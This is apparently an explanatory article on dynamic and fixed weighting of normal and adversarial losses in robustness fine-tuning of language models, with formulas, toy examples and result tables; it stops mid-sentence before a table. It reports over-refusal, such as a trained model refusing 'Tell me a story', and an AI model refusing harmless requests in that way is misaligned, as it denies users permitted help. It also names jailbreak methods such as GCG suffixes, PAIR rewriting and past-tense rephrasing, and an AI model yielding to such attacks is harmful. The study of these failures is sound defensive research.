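# Dynamic weighting of normal and adversarial training objectives in fine-tuning language models for robustness

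## What are the normal and adversarial objectives, and why do they compete?

Dynamic weighting methods train a language model on two objectives at once. One objective keeps the model good at ordinary work, and the other helps it withstand inputs deliberately altered to make it fail. Training multiplies each objective by a number, its loss weight, and adds the results. In fixed-weight mixing, the older and simpler practice, developers set the weights once. A dynamic method changes them during training, using a rule based on the state of training. The choice of weights matters because progress on one objective often worsens performance on the other.

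### Training on ordinary examples

A language model's behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, written as θ. The model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every possible continuation. Pre-training sets the parameters using a huge body of general text. Fine-tuning then adjusts them using a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", or instructions paired with good answers.

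The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct output. The loss is 0.105 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. For a written reply, the loss is the sum of these values over all its tokens.

To lower the loss, training computes its gradient, which gives how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. A gradient step then moves every parameter slightly in the opposite direction, θ ← θ − ηg, where g is the gradient and η is a small number called the learning rate. Fine-tuning repeats this step many times, each time on a small batch of examples. The normal loss, which papers also call the clean, natural or utility loss, is the average loss on ordinary, unaltered examples.

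### Training on the worst input

A low normal loss is no protection against an attacker. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, cite a classifier of Yelp reviews, built on the language model BERT, whose accuracy fell from 95.6% on the standard test to 6.8% on an adversarial one. The standard remedy is adversarial training, and its usual formula comes from work on image classifiers by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

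$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum in the formula is the largest loss L that any change δ from an allowed set S can cause on an input x with correct output y. Training chooses the parameters θ that make the average of this worst loss over the training examples (the 𝔼) as small as possible. In practice, the two parts alternate. A search finds an altered input that gives the current model a high loss, a gradient step trains the model on that input, and the search starts again on the updated model. The loss on these altered inputs is the adversarial loss.

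If the worst loss over all changes in S is small, then no change in S can fool the model. This guarantee covers only changes in S, and the search only approximates the maximum, so the true worst loss may be higher than the one it finds.

For text, "x + δ" needs some interpretation, since nobody can add 0.01 to a word. Three kinds of alteration are common in training:

- **Word substitutions** replace words in the input with near-synonyms or other plausible words. The rest of the sentence stays, and the meaning is supposed to survive.
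- **Adversarial suffixes** leave the original request intact and append a string of extra tokens after it.
- **Embedding-space attacks** leave the tokens alone and slightly shift the vectors of numbers (embeddings) that represent them inside the model. The shifted vectors need not correspond to any text that a person could type.

Searching over word substitutions takes far more computation than searching over embeddings. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) point out in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* that a sentence of m words with n candidate replacements for each has (n+1)^m possible versions. For 20 words and five candidates, that makes about 3.7 quadrillion. Embeddings vary continuously, so a search can follow the gradient instead, which is why much recent adversarial training of chat models uses them.

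### Two settings that share a vocabulary

Papers on text classifiers and papers on chat models use the same words for rather different problems.

In text classification, the altered input keeps its correct label. A positive film review is still positive after a few words are replaced with synonyms, so the same answer minimizes both losses. If S includes the option of changing nothing, the worst loss on an example can never be smaller than its normal loss, so a model that drove the worst loss to zero would also drive the normal loss to zero. The objectives compete because real models fall short of that ideal and have to divide limited capacity between the two. Mądry and colleagues found that image networks needed much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images correctly.

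With text, altering an example can also change its correct label. Altinisik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge the sentiment of film reviews and compared several kinds of adversarial training. On the smaller of their two review collections, training on word substitutions lowered the average success rate of four attacks from 62.0% to 56.1–57.2%. Accuracy on ordinary reviews from the same collection fell from 85.27% to 83.58–84.61%. On Yelp reviews, which the model had not trained on, accuracy fell further, from 87.06% to 80.41–83.62%. They suggest that some substitutions change a sentence's meaning, so the model learns from wrong labels.

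By contrast, the better variant of their embedding-space training slightly raised accuracy on both collections but did little or nothing for robustness to word-substitution attacks. Liu and colleagues reported gains in both accuracy and robustness when they applied embedding-space changes during pre-training as well. So the two objectives do not always compete in classification. Small shifts of the embeddings may mainly smooth the model, which helps on ordinary inputs too.

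In a chat model the two losses ask for different behaviour on different data. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, set out the usual form. Each adversarial example has a harmful request x, a safe reply y (in their experiments always "Sorry, I can't do that") and a harmful reply ŷ. The search looks for the alteration δ* that makes ŷ most probable, and the loss on the altered request is

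$$L_a = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta^*) + \log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta^*)$$

Lowering the adversarial loss makes refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely. The normal loss is standard cross-entropy on ordinary instructions and their answers, so lowering it makes the model more likely to answer. The model must learn which prompts to refuse and which to answer.

This differs from the formula of Mądry and colleagues in two ways. The search maximises the probability of one particular harmful reply rather than L_a, so a small L_a does not guarantee that every permitted alteration will fail. The second term also has no lower bound, because the logarithm of the probability of ŷ falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore add a cut-off beyond which further decreases count for almost nothing. Without it, training could keep lowering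 the loss by suppressing a reply that the model would already never give.

### The combined objective and its two gradients

In both settings the model minimises a weighted sum,

$$L = w_n L_n + w_a L_a,$$

where L_n is the normal loss, L_a the adversarial loss, and w_n and w_a their loss weights. Papers write this in several ways. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, fix w_n at 1 and call the other weight α. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, who study image classifiers, use 1 − λ and λ. The gradient of the sum is w_n g_n + w_a g_a, where g_n and g_a are the gradients of the two losses. A long gradient moves the parameters further than a short one at the same weight, so an objective's actual share in the update, its effective weight, depends on gradient size as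 well.

A toy model with two parameters, a and b, shows what can go wrong. Let the normal loss be ½(a − 2)² + ½(b − 1)², which is lowest at (2, 1), and the adversarial loss ½(a + 2)² + ½(b − 2)², which is lowest at (−2, 2). Start at (0, 0). The normal gradient there is (−2, −1) and the adversarial gradient is (2, −2). Both call for a larger b, but the normal loss needs a larger a and the adversarial loss a smaller one. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 gives:

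| Gradient used | New (a, b) | Normal loss | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | (0, 0) | 2.500 | 4.000 |
| Normal only | (0.2, 0.1) | 2.025 | 4.225 |
| Adversarial only | (−0.2, 0.2) | 2.740 | 3.240 |
| Sum, weights 1 and 1 | (0, 0.3) | 2.245 | 3.445 |
| Sum, weights 1 and 3 | (−0.4, 0.7) | 2.925 | 2.125 |

A gradient step on either loss alone raises the other because the inner product of the two gradients, (−2)(2) + (−1)(−2) = −2, is negative. This means that the gradients point more than 90 degrees apart, which researchers call gradient conflict. A step on a weighted sum of the losses can still lower both. With w_n at 1, any w_a between 0.25 and 2.5 does so here if the step is small enough, but at a w_a of 3 the normal loss rises.

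That window closes as training goes on. With equal weights, the toy model ends at (0, 1.5), where the gradients are (−2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5) and cancel. Xue and colleagues use the case of exactly opposite gradients to argue that a weighted average can leave training stuck. It can, but the weighted gradients also cancel at the minimum of any weighted sum, so a stall alone does not show that training went wrong. At (0, 1.5) no move improves both losses, and changing the weights can only produce a different compromise. A weight of 1 on the normal loss and 3 on the adversarial loss would end at (−1, 1.75), with a normal loss of 4.78 and an adversarial loss of 0.53.

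### Does the conflict occur in real models?

Xue and colleagues link conflict between the objectives to attack strength in image classifiers. They measure conflict by multiplying the lengths of the normal and adversarial gradients by one minus the cosine of the angle between them, and prove an upper bound on this measure that grows with the square of the largest change the attack may make to an image. The bound does not prove that the measure itself grows, but in their test on a simple classifier of handwritten digits it grew almost quadratically, while accuracy fell on both ordinary and attacked digits. Because the measure combines gradient length and direction, it can be large even when the gradients are not opposed.

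For language models, the direct evidence of conflict comes mostly from work on keeping a model safe while it is fine-tuned on a new task. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports a negative inner product between the task gradient and the safety gradient in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) treats a negative inner product as a warning that the next update will degrade safety, and *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses projection to remove the part of the task gradient that opposes the safety gradient. The safety gradient in these papers is not necessarily adversarial, so the findings make conflict likely in adversarial fine-tuning but do not measure it.

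Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, show where on the normal side the damage may fall. They looked at the gradients of Llama-2-7B-Chat during safety training, again without adversarial alterations. The gradients of harmful requests resembled one another closely and pointed along a few shared directions, so that they add up. The gradients of plainly harmless requests had little in common with them. In between lay harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. For such a request, let g_help be the gradient that teaches the correct, helpful answer, g_refuse the one that would teach a refusal, and g_harm the combined gradient of the harmful requests. One small step along g_harm changes the model's preference for refusing, measured as the log-probability of the refusal minus that of the helpful answer, by approximately

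$$\eta\,\langle g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}},\; g_{\text{harm}}\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. Chen and colleagues found that g_harm lines up better with g_refuse than with g_help, which makes the change positive. Learning to refuse harmful requests thus drags their harmless look-alikes along. A normal loss computed only on plainly harmless instructions could stay low while this happens, and a weighting rule that reads that loss would see nothing amiss. Chen and colleagues also considered giving the harmful gradients less weight, and warn that this may weaken refusal of requests that really are harmful.

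### Measuring the balance

Three measurements are used to evaluate the trained model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that produce a harmful or wrong output (lower is better). For a classifier, success means a wrong label. For a chat model, someone has to judge the reply. Fu and Wang try each attack prompt five times, have another language model decide whether each reply is harmful, and average the results. Utility is performance on ordinary tasks and harmless requests. Fu and Wang measure it as the rate at which a judge model prefers the trained model's answers to those of an older reference model, corrected for length, where 50% means equal quality. Over-refusal is when the model refuses harmless requests.

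Attack success rate (ASR) alone is not enough to evaluate a model, because a model that refuses everything scores a perfect 0%. Xhonneux and colleagues explain that chat-model training includes a normal loss because earlier researchers found that without it, the model could end up answering every prompt with a stock refusal. Even with the normal loss, one model from that earlier work refused "Tell me a story" but complied when the request began with "Could you please". It also answered a request for bomb-making instructions phrased in the same polite form. The model had apparently learned to refuse a style of sentence, which made it both over-cautious and easy to attack. Standard question-answering benchmarks largely failed to detect this, since testers usually run them without chat formatting.

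The opposite failure is a model that stays helpful but is easy to attack, as several ordinary chat models are before adversarial training. Fu and Wang measured six models before and after embedding-space adversarial training, with the adversarial weight at 0.5 throughout. The ASR figures below are for GCG, a widely used suffix attack.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Utility before | Utility after |
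|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 76.86% | 36.66% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 90.96% | 15.76% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 86.70% | 67.51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 85.99% | 45.71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 91.14% | 77.07% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 63.96% | 41.75% |

Every model became harder to attack but less useful, and the tradeoff varied widely. Qwen2.5-7B lost 14 points of utility while its attack success rate fell by about 51 points, whereas Llama-3.1-8B lost 40 points of utility while its attack success rate fell by less than 8. The same weight evidently produces a different balance on different models. The utility score also does not distinguish refusals from poor answers, so some of the loss may come from over-refusal and some from damage to the model's abilities.

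Each row shows one of many compromises the model could have reached. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma with a related method, varying the permitted size of the alteration and one setting of the loss. The results ranged from models with high robustness and no utility to models slightly more useful than the original and easier to attack. The best combinations of robustness and utility in such a range form a trade-off curve.

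## How are the two objectives mixed with fixed weights?

The main forms of fixed-weight mixing come from research on image classifiers between 2014 and 2019, and methods for chat models later adapted them.

### The equal mixture

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained image classifiers on a mixture of the two losses:

$$\alpha\,L(x,y) + (1-\alpha)\,L(x+\delta,\,y), \qquad \delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

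The normal loss has weight α and the adversarial loss has weight 1 − α. The alteration δ is computed in a single step, which moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss. They set α to 0.5 in all their experiments and did not search for a better value, writing that their initial guess worked well enough that they felt no need to explore others.

Mixing the two objectives reduced error on both ordinary and attacked handwritten digits. One network's error on ordinary digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network averaged 0.782% over five runs. The larger network's error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained with random noise instead still misclassified 86% to 90% of attacked digits, so the gain came from changing the inputs in the worst-case direction. However, both training and testing used the one-step attack, and attacks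 that repeat the step many times usually cause more errors.

Goodfellow and colleagues also found that error on ordinary validation digits leveled off while error on adversarial ones was still changing, so they used the adversarial error to decide when to stop training.

On larger image collections, the normal loss can reduce robustness. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) starts from the same mixture on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with each clean photograph in the batch beside its adversarial version. Removing all the clean photographs, which leaves the pure adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues (α = 0), raised accuracy under attack by 18.3%.

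### TRADES: a penalty for changing the prediction

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, built a different mixture from a simple identity. A classifier fails under attack either because it is already wrong on the unaltered example (natural error), or because it is right but a permitted change pushes the example across its decision boundary (boundary error). The error rate under attack is therefore

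$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

A mixture that gives weight w to the error under attack and 1 − w to the natural error equals R_nat + w·R_bdy, because the error under attack is R_nat + R_bdy. An equal mixture therefore gives boundary errors half the weight of natural errors, and pure adversarial training gives them equal weight. Since w cannot exceed 1, no such mixture can give boundary errors more weight than natural errors.

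A toy example from the same paper shows how the weight affects which classifier is preferred. The line from 0 to 1 is divided into stripes of width ε with alternating negative and positive labels, and an attacker can move any point by up to ε. A classifier that reproduces the stripes has no natural error, but its boundary error is 100% because the attacker can push every point into a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error. With weight w on boundary errors, the total is w for the first classifier and ½ for the second. The totals are equal under the equal mixture (w = ½), and any larger w favours the classifier that always answers "positive".

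Error rates have no useful gradient, so training needs a smooth substitute. Zhang and colleagues called theirs TRADES. The usual form for several classes, which *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives, is

$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x) \;+\; \beta \max_{x' \in S(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x')\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big).$$

S(x) is the set of permitted versions of x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only when they match. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the original input and 0.6 under attack. The normal loss is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.311, so the total is 0.42 when β is 1 and 1.97 when β is 6.

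The penalty never uses the correct label. If a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.2 and the attack doesn't change its prediction, the penalty is zero, whereas the adversarial loss in an equal mixture would be 1.61. In TRADES, only the normal loss trains the model towards the correct label. With a very large β, the model can do well on the combined objective by giving every input the same prediction, like the classifier that always answers "positive".

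Zhang and colleagues report that TRADES reached about 57% accuracy against attackers with full access to the model, compared with at most about 47% for earlier defences. Their entry won a 2018 competition with roughly 2,000 submissions.

β differs from α in that it has no upper limit and does not divide a fixed total. Raising it also lengthens the combined gradient, which under plain gradient descent acts like a higher learning rate. A sweep over β therefore changes the step size along with the balance unless the learning rate falls to match. Nor does one value suit every task: RIFT, a later method for fine-tuning language-model classifiers, uses a different β for each dataset.

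### Continuous Adversarial Training for chat models

The standard fixed-weight recipe for chat models is Continuous Adversarial Training (CAT), which Xhonneux and colleagues introduced in 2024. Its adversarial loss has the two parts described earlier, one for the refusal y and one for the harmful reply ŷ, both under an embedding-space attack δ*. The full objective, with the weights they used, is

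$$0.5\,\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta^*)\big] + 0.5\,\big[\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^*)\big] + 1.0\,\big[-\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)\big],$$

where x_u and y_u are an ordinary instruction and its answer.

| Term | Effect of lowering it | Weight | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward | The refusal becomes more likely | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Away | The harmful reply becomes less likely | 0.5 | −5 (−7.5 for Llama-2) |
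| Utility | The ordinary answer becomes more likely | 1.0 | None |

Xhonneux and colleagues took the three weights from R2D2, an earlier method that trains on adversarial suffixes. Once a loss L′ falls below its cut-off c, training replaces it with 0.999c + 0.001L′, which shrinks its gradient to a thousandth of its size. The paper's main text reverses the inequality, but its appendix describes clamping values below the threshold, which fits the purpose. The toward cut-off corresponds to a probability of about 0.61 for the refusal, or for each of its tokens on average if the loss is a per-token mean. The away cut-off corresponds to about 0.0067 for the harmful reply, and about 0.0006 for Llama-2.

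CAT's weights are nominally fixed, but its cut-offs act as a crude form of dynamic weighting because their effect depends on the current losses. When both adversarial terms are below their thresholds, nearly all of the update comes from the normal loss. If a later attack pushes a term back above its threshold, that term regains its full weight.

The models that Xhonneux and colleagues trained were small ones from 2023 and 2024. Four of them had these results on the suffix attack GCG, on answer quality as scored out of ten by a judge model, and on 40 harmless requests in the same imperative style as the harmful ones:

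| Model | GCG success before | GCG success after | Quality before | Quality after | Harmless answered before | Harmless answered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 70% | 5% | 5.76 | 4.64 | 100% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% | 5% | 8.14 | 7.39 | 97.5% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% | 17.5% | 6.74 | 5.81 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.5% | 5% | 6.27 | 6.04 | 97.5% | 95% |

The same three weights made Phi-3-mini refuse 13 more of 40 harmless requests and made Gemma refuse none, although Gemma lost more answer quality. Robustness also varied by attack. PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the harmful request, succeeded 40% of the time on Phi-3-mini, the same as before training, and 77.5% of the time on Mistral, down from 90%. The attack tests used only 40 harmful requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points.

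A variant called CAPO drops the normal loss. It compares the model's probabilities with those of the original model and stops training once the preference for refusing has grown by a set margin. On Phi-3-mini, CAPO reduced the success rates of GCG and PAIR attacks to 0%, and the model still answered 90% of harmless requests. On Gemma, GCG succeeded more often after CAPO than after CAT (17.5% against 5%). CAPO also ran for 20 epochs (passes through the data) and CAT for five, so differences in their results may not be due to the loss alone. Still, the results suggest that the form of a loss can matter as much as its weight. Later work on CAT mostly keeps the objective and changes how much each adversarial example counts.

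### Mixing by share of the data

Many training runs set the balance through the data and leave the loss weights alone. The two methods are closely related. Let g_a be the average gradient over adversarial examples and g_n the average over normal ones. Draw each training example from the adversarial set with probability 0.8 and from the normal set with probability 0.2, and give every example the same weight. The expected gradient is then

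$$0.8\,g_a + 0.2\,g_n,$$

which is also the gradient of 0.8L_a + 0.2L_n. Averaging over a batch does not change the expectation. If a share p of the data is adversarial and the losses carry weights as well, the two multiply, giving p·w_a·g_a + (1 − p)·w_n·g_n.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) uses both controls at once. Of the m images in a batch, k are adversarial, each with a weight λ of 0.3 against 1 for a clean image, and the sum is divided by the total weight:

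$$\frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\Big(\sum_{\text{clean}} L_i + \lambda \sum_{\text{adversarial}} L_j\Big)$$

If half the batch is adversarial, the adversarial images carry 0.3/1.3 of the total weight, or about 23%.

CAT uses seven ordinary examples for every harmful one. Its formula averages over each dataset separately, so this ratio affects only how noisy each average is. If the code averaged over the whole batch, each weight would be multiplied by its dataset's share of the examples, and the utility term would count 14 times as much as the toward term instead of twice as much.

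Changing the batch composition and weighting the losses can give the same expected gradient but different amounts of noise. If gradients in both sets have variance σ² around their averages, a batch of eight adversarial and two normal examples at equal weight gives a variance of σ²/10. A batch of five each, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, gives 0.136σ², which is 36% more. The ranking reverses if normal gradients have more than four times the variance of adversarial ones. If each example is instead drawn at random with an 80% chance of being adversarial, about 11% of ten-example batches contain no normal examples. Each adversarial example also needs its own attack search, so a batch with eight of them takes 60% more attack computation than a batch with five.

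Answer length can greatly change the balance between the two objectives. If a batch has eight refusals of eight tokens each and two ordinary answers of 200 tokens each, the refusals are 80% of the examples but only 64 of the 464 tokens, so averaging the loss over all tokens gives them 14% of the weight. Averaging within each answer first and then across answers restores the 80%. Classifiers avoid this problem because each example has one label. However, image classifiers often use batch normalization, which rescales an image's internal values using statistics of the whole batch. Changing the share of adversarial images in a batch then also changes the model's outputs, whereas changing a loss weight does not.

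Small adversarial shares are common in text classification. Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, trained BERT on hate speech, political bias and gender bias in turn, with and without adversarial examples as 10% of the training data. The final models gave mixed results against A2T, a word-substitution attack:

| Test set | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | ASR without | ASR with |
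|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 69.94% | 69.78% | 21.55% | 25.3% |
| Political bias | 62.42% | 68.18% | 29.73% | 28.18% |
| Gender bias | 70.6% | 68.59% | 33.1% | 26.43% |

The adversarial examples clearly helped on gender bias, the last task in the sequence. On hate speech, the first task, the attack succeeded more often with these examples than without them. The effect of a 10% share therefore varies by task, even within one model.

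### Baseline settings in a 2026 comparison

Recent work still relies on fixed mixtures as baselines, and their settings vary widely. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, studied classifiers built on language models and aimed to make adversarial training cheaper. Their method freezes the model and trains a small correction to its internal representations. It also searches for attacks on a smaller copy of the model, with a quarter of the neurons removed from its MLP blocks. This cut computation per step by 29.6% on average compared with latent adversarial training (LAT), which attacks the model's internal representations and updates all its parameters. The results for Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews were:

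| Method | Mixture | Parameters trained | Clean accuracy | GCG success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | None | None | 98% | 97% |
| R2D2 | 80% adversarial data, 20% clean | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| CAT | Weights 1 (clean) and 0.5 (adversarial) | 0.56% | 98% | 8% |
| LAT | Weights 1 and 1 | 100% | 95% | 2% |
| Low-rank method | Weights 1 and 1 | 0.0066% | 98% | 15% |

The adversarial objective gets 80% of the total weight in R2D2, 33% in CAT, and 50% in LAT and the low-rank method. R2D2 was the least robust of the four, but this is weak evidence about the effect of the weights because the methods also differ in their attacks, learning rates and number of trainable parameters. He and colleagues add that R2D2 might improve with more rounds of training. The test may also have overstated R2D2's robustness, because by their description the training attacks and the final test draw on the same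 split of the data.

He and colleagues normally trained R2D2 with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of eight. For Llama-3.1-8B, they cut the learning rate to 5 × 10⁻⁶ and the batch size to four "to prevent clean-accuracy collapse", but kept the 80/20 mixture. The lower learning rate thus helped preserve the normal objective at the same nominal balance, plausibly because a large step in a mostly adversarial direction can overshoot. It may also have reduced robustness, since each round still had a fixed number of steps. GCG succeeded against R2D2 19% of the time on Pythia-1.4B and 35% on Qwen-2.5-3B, both trained at the higher rate, but those runs also used different models and numbers of rounds.

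Results also varied across datasets when the weight was fixed at 1. With the low-rank method on Pythia-1.4B, GCG attacks succeeded 8% of the time on spam detection, 33% on film reviews and 52% on a password-matching task. The password prompts are only 12 to 20 tokens long, so a ten-token suffix changes them far more than it changes the prompts in the other tasks.

### Nominal and effective weights

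Because gradients differ in length, an objective's effective weight can be far from its nominal weight, the number that the developer sets. Suppose the normal gradient is (1, 0), with length 1, and the adversarial gradient is (−4, 3), with length 5. The inner product is −4, so they conflict. A step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the losses by approximately these amounts:

| Weights (normal, adversarial) | Weighted lengths | Adversarial share | Change in normal loss | Change in adversarial loss |
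|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 and 2.5 | 83% | +0.150 | −1.050 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8 and 1.0 | 56% | 0 | −0.180 |
| 0.83, 0.17 | 0.83 and 0.83 | 50% | −0.017 | −0.083 |

The adversarial share, or effective weight, is the length of the adversarial part of the update divided by the sum of the lengths of the adversarial and normal parts. With equal nominal weights, this share is five-sixths and the normal loss rises. The normal loss falls only when its weight exceeds 0.8.

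Cross-entropy makes such imbalances common. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of that token. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.95 on an ordinary example and 0.2 on an attacked one, the gradient sizes are 0.05 and 0.8. With equal weights, the attacked example's gradient is then 16 times as large. This gap narrows as the model learns to resist the attack, so the effective weights change during training even though the nominal weights are fixed.

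The away term's gradient with respect to the score of the harmful token, by contrast, has size 1 − p̂, where p̂ is the probability of that token, so it grows as the harmful reply becomes less likely. At a refusal probability of 0.99 and a harmful probability of 0.01, the toward term has a gradient of size 0.01 and the away term has one of 0.99, although both have a weight of 0.5. This is consistent with preliminary experiments by Xhonneux and colleagues, in which the away loss tended to dominate and the models that overfitted to it stopped answering harmless requests. They also tried a form that R2D2's developers had suggested, −log(1 − p̂), whose gradient fades as p̂ falls. It worked considerably worse than the cut-offs, and they could not find a setting that made the model both robust and useful.

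The effect of fixed weights also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Adam and its relatives divide each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradient, so multiplying the whole loss by ten changes little, but the ratio between the two weights still matters. Xhonneux and colleagues also capped the length of the combined gradient at 0.3. If a large adversarial gradient brings that length to 3, the cap scales the whole gradient down tenfold, including the normal part.

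### Weights for prompts and responses

The most thorough sweep of fixed weights in language-model fine-tuning concerns a different pair of losses. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, looked at ordinary instruction tuning, with no attacks, and separated the loss on the tokens of the user's prompt from the loss on the tokens of the response:

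$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\Big(\lambda_p \sum_{\text{prompt}} \log p + \lambda_r \sum_{\text{response}} \log p\Big)$$

N is the number of tokens with a non-zero weight. The usual practice sets λ_p to 0 and λ_r to 1. The experiments covered six values for each weight, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, on five models and three training datasets. Excluding the pair (0, 0), which trains nothing, this gave 525 trained models.

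The usual pair of weights never had the best average score across five benchmarks. The best pair beat it by 6.55% on average, but the gain ranged from 0.45% for Llama-3.2-1B on one dataset to 20.25% for Mistral-7B on another. In the Mistral-7B case, the best weights were 0.6 for prompts and 0.4 for responses. These gains probably overstate what a developer could expect, because the best of 35 pairs was chosen using the same benchmarks that measured the gain. Some pairs also have the same ratio and differ only in overall scale, so part of the grid may vary the step size more than the balance between the two weights.

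The best weights also varied by benchmark. The best response weight averaged 0.43 on a benchmark of precise instruction-following and 0.64 on one of conversational quality. Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that no single set of weights is best across models or datasets.

Effective weight may explain some of the variation. The formula pools all tokens, so at equal weights a 20-token prompt with a 200-token response supplies only 9% of the loss terms. A longer prompt supplies a larger share, so it needs a smaller weight to have the same influence. Consistent with this, the best prompt weight tended to be smaller for longer prompts and larger when responses were longer relative to prompts. These correlations are only suggestive because they come from three training datasets and five benchmarks.

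The findings do not carry over directly to adversarial training, where the losses can push the model toward opposite behaviour. Chatterjee and colleagues do give a reason to doubt any constant weight, because the best values seem to depend on the probabilities the model already assigns to the prompts and responses, which change during training. They suggest adapting the weights during training. An adaptive rule would still have to outperform a sweep of fixed weights with the same tuning budget.

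## What kinds of generalisation is dynamic weighting meant to improve?

Researchers who change the weights during training usually hope the model will generalise better, meaning that what it learns will carry over to inputs outside the training set. They differ on which abilities should carry over. *Unified Enhancement of the Generalization and Robustness of Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines generalisation as handling unseen or out-of-domain data and treats robustness as a separate property. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to robustness itself. Its example of a generalisation failure is a model that refuses a harmful request but answers it when it is rephrased in the past tense. E²AT, a defence whose weights follow the running size of each loss, is also said to improve generalisation,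 but that claim is hard to interpret without knowing which ability improved.

| Ability | Usual test | How a poor balance harms it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new ordinary data | Accuracy on unaltered test examples, from the training source or another one | Training overwrites useful features from pre-training |
| Robustness to the trained attack on new prompts | ASR of the training attack on held-out examples | The model memorises the adversarial training set |
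| Robustness to new kinds of attack | ASR of attacks left out of training | The model learns to resist only the training attack |
| Normal behaviour on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | Share of such requests that the model answers | The model falls back on a stock refusal |

### Accuracy on new ordinary data

In 2020 Liu and colleagues claimed that adversarial training can raise ordinary accuracy. Their method, ALUM, pre-trains BERT on Wikipedia for a million steps. For the first 500,000 steps the model trains only on BERT's two ordinary tasks, predicting masked words and judging whether one sentence directly followed another in the source text. The loss then gains a penalty, with a weight of 10, for how much the model's predictions change under a tiny embedding-space attack. Like the penalty in TRADES, it compares the model's predictions with and without the attack and doesn't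 use the correct answer. This suits masked words because several words often fit the same gap. ALUM is a schedule, not dynamic weighting proper, because the adversarial weight rises from 0 to 10 at a fixed step regardless of the state of training.

Adversarial steps take longer than ordinary ones. For a fair comparison, Liu and colleagues also trained a control for 1.6 million ordinary steps, which took about as long as ALUM. They then fine-tuned all three models in the ordinary way:

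| Model | SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | MNLI (accuracy) | Adversarial SQuAD (F1) | ANLI (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 1.0M steps | 88.5 | 76.5 | 84.5 | 54.0 | 47.4 |
| BERT, 1.6M steps | 89.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 56.2 | 47.8 |
| ALUM, 1.0M steps | 90.8 | 80.2 | 85.8 | 60.4 | 50.1 |

SQuAD tests reading comprehension, and MNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another. The last two columns show results on harder versions of these tasks, with distracting sentences or examples that people wrote to fool earlier models. Longer ordinary training accounts for 15% to 48% of ALUM's gain, depending on the test, and the adversarial penalty plausibly accounts for the rest. Liu and colleagues call the results on the harder datasets "robustness", but these datasets are fixed, and nobody searched for inputs that would fool the finished ALUM model.

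Altinisik and colleagues did run such searches in their 2022 comparison, on BERT models fine-tuned for film reviews. The smaller of their two review collections has come up already. These are the results for the larger one, IMDB, with ASR averaged over four word-substitution attacks:
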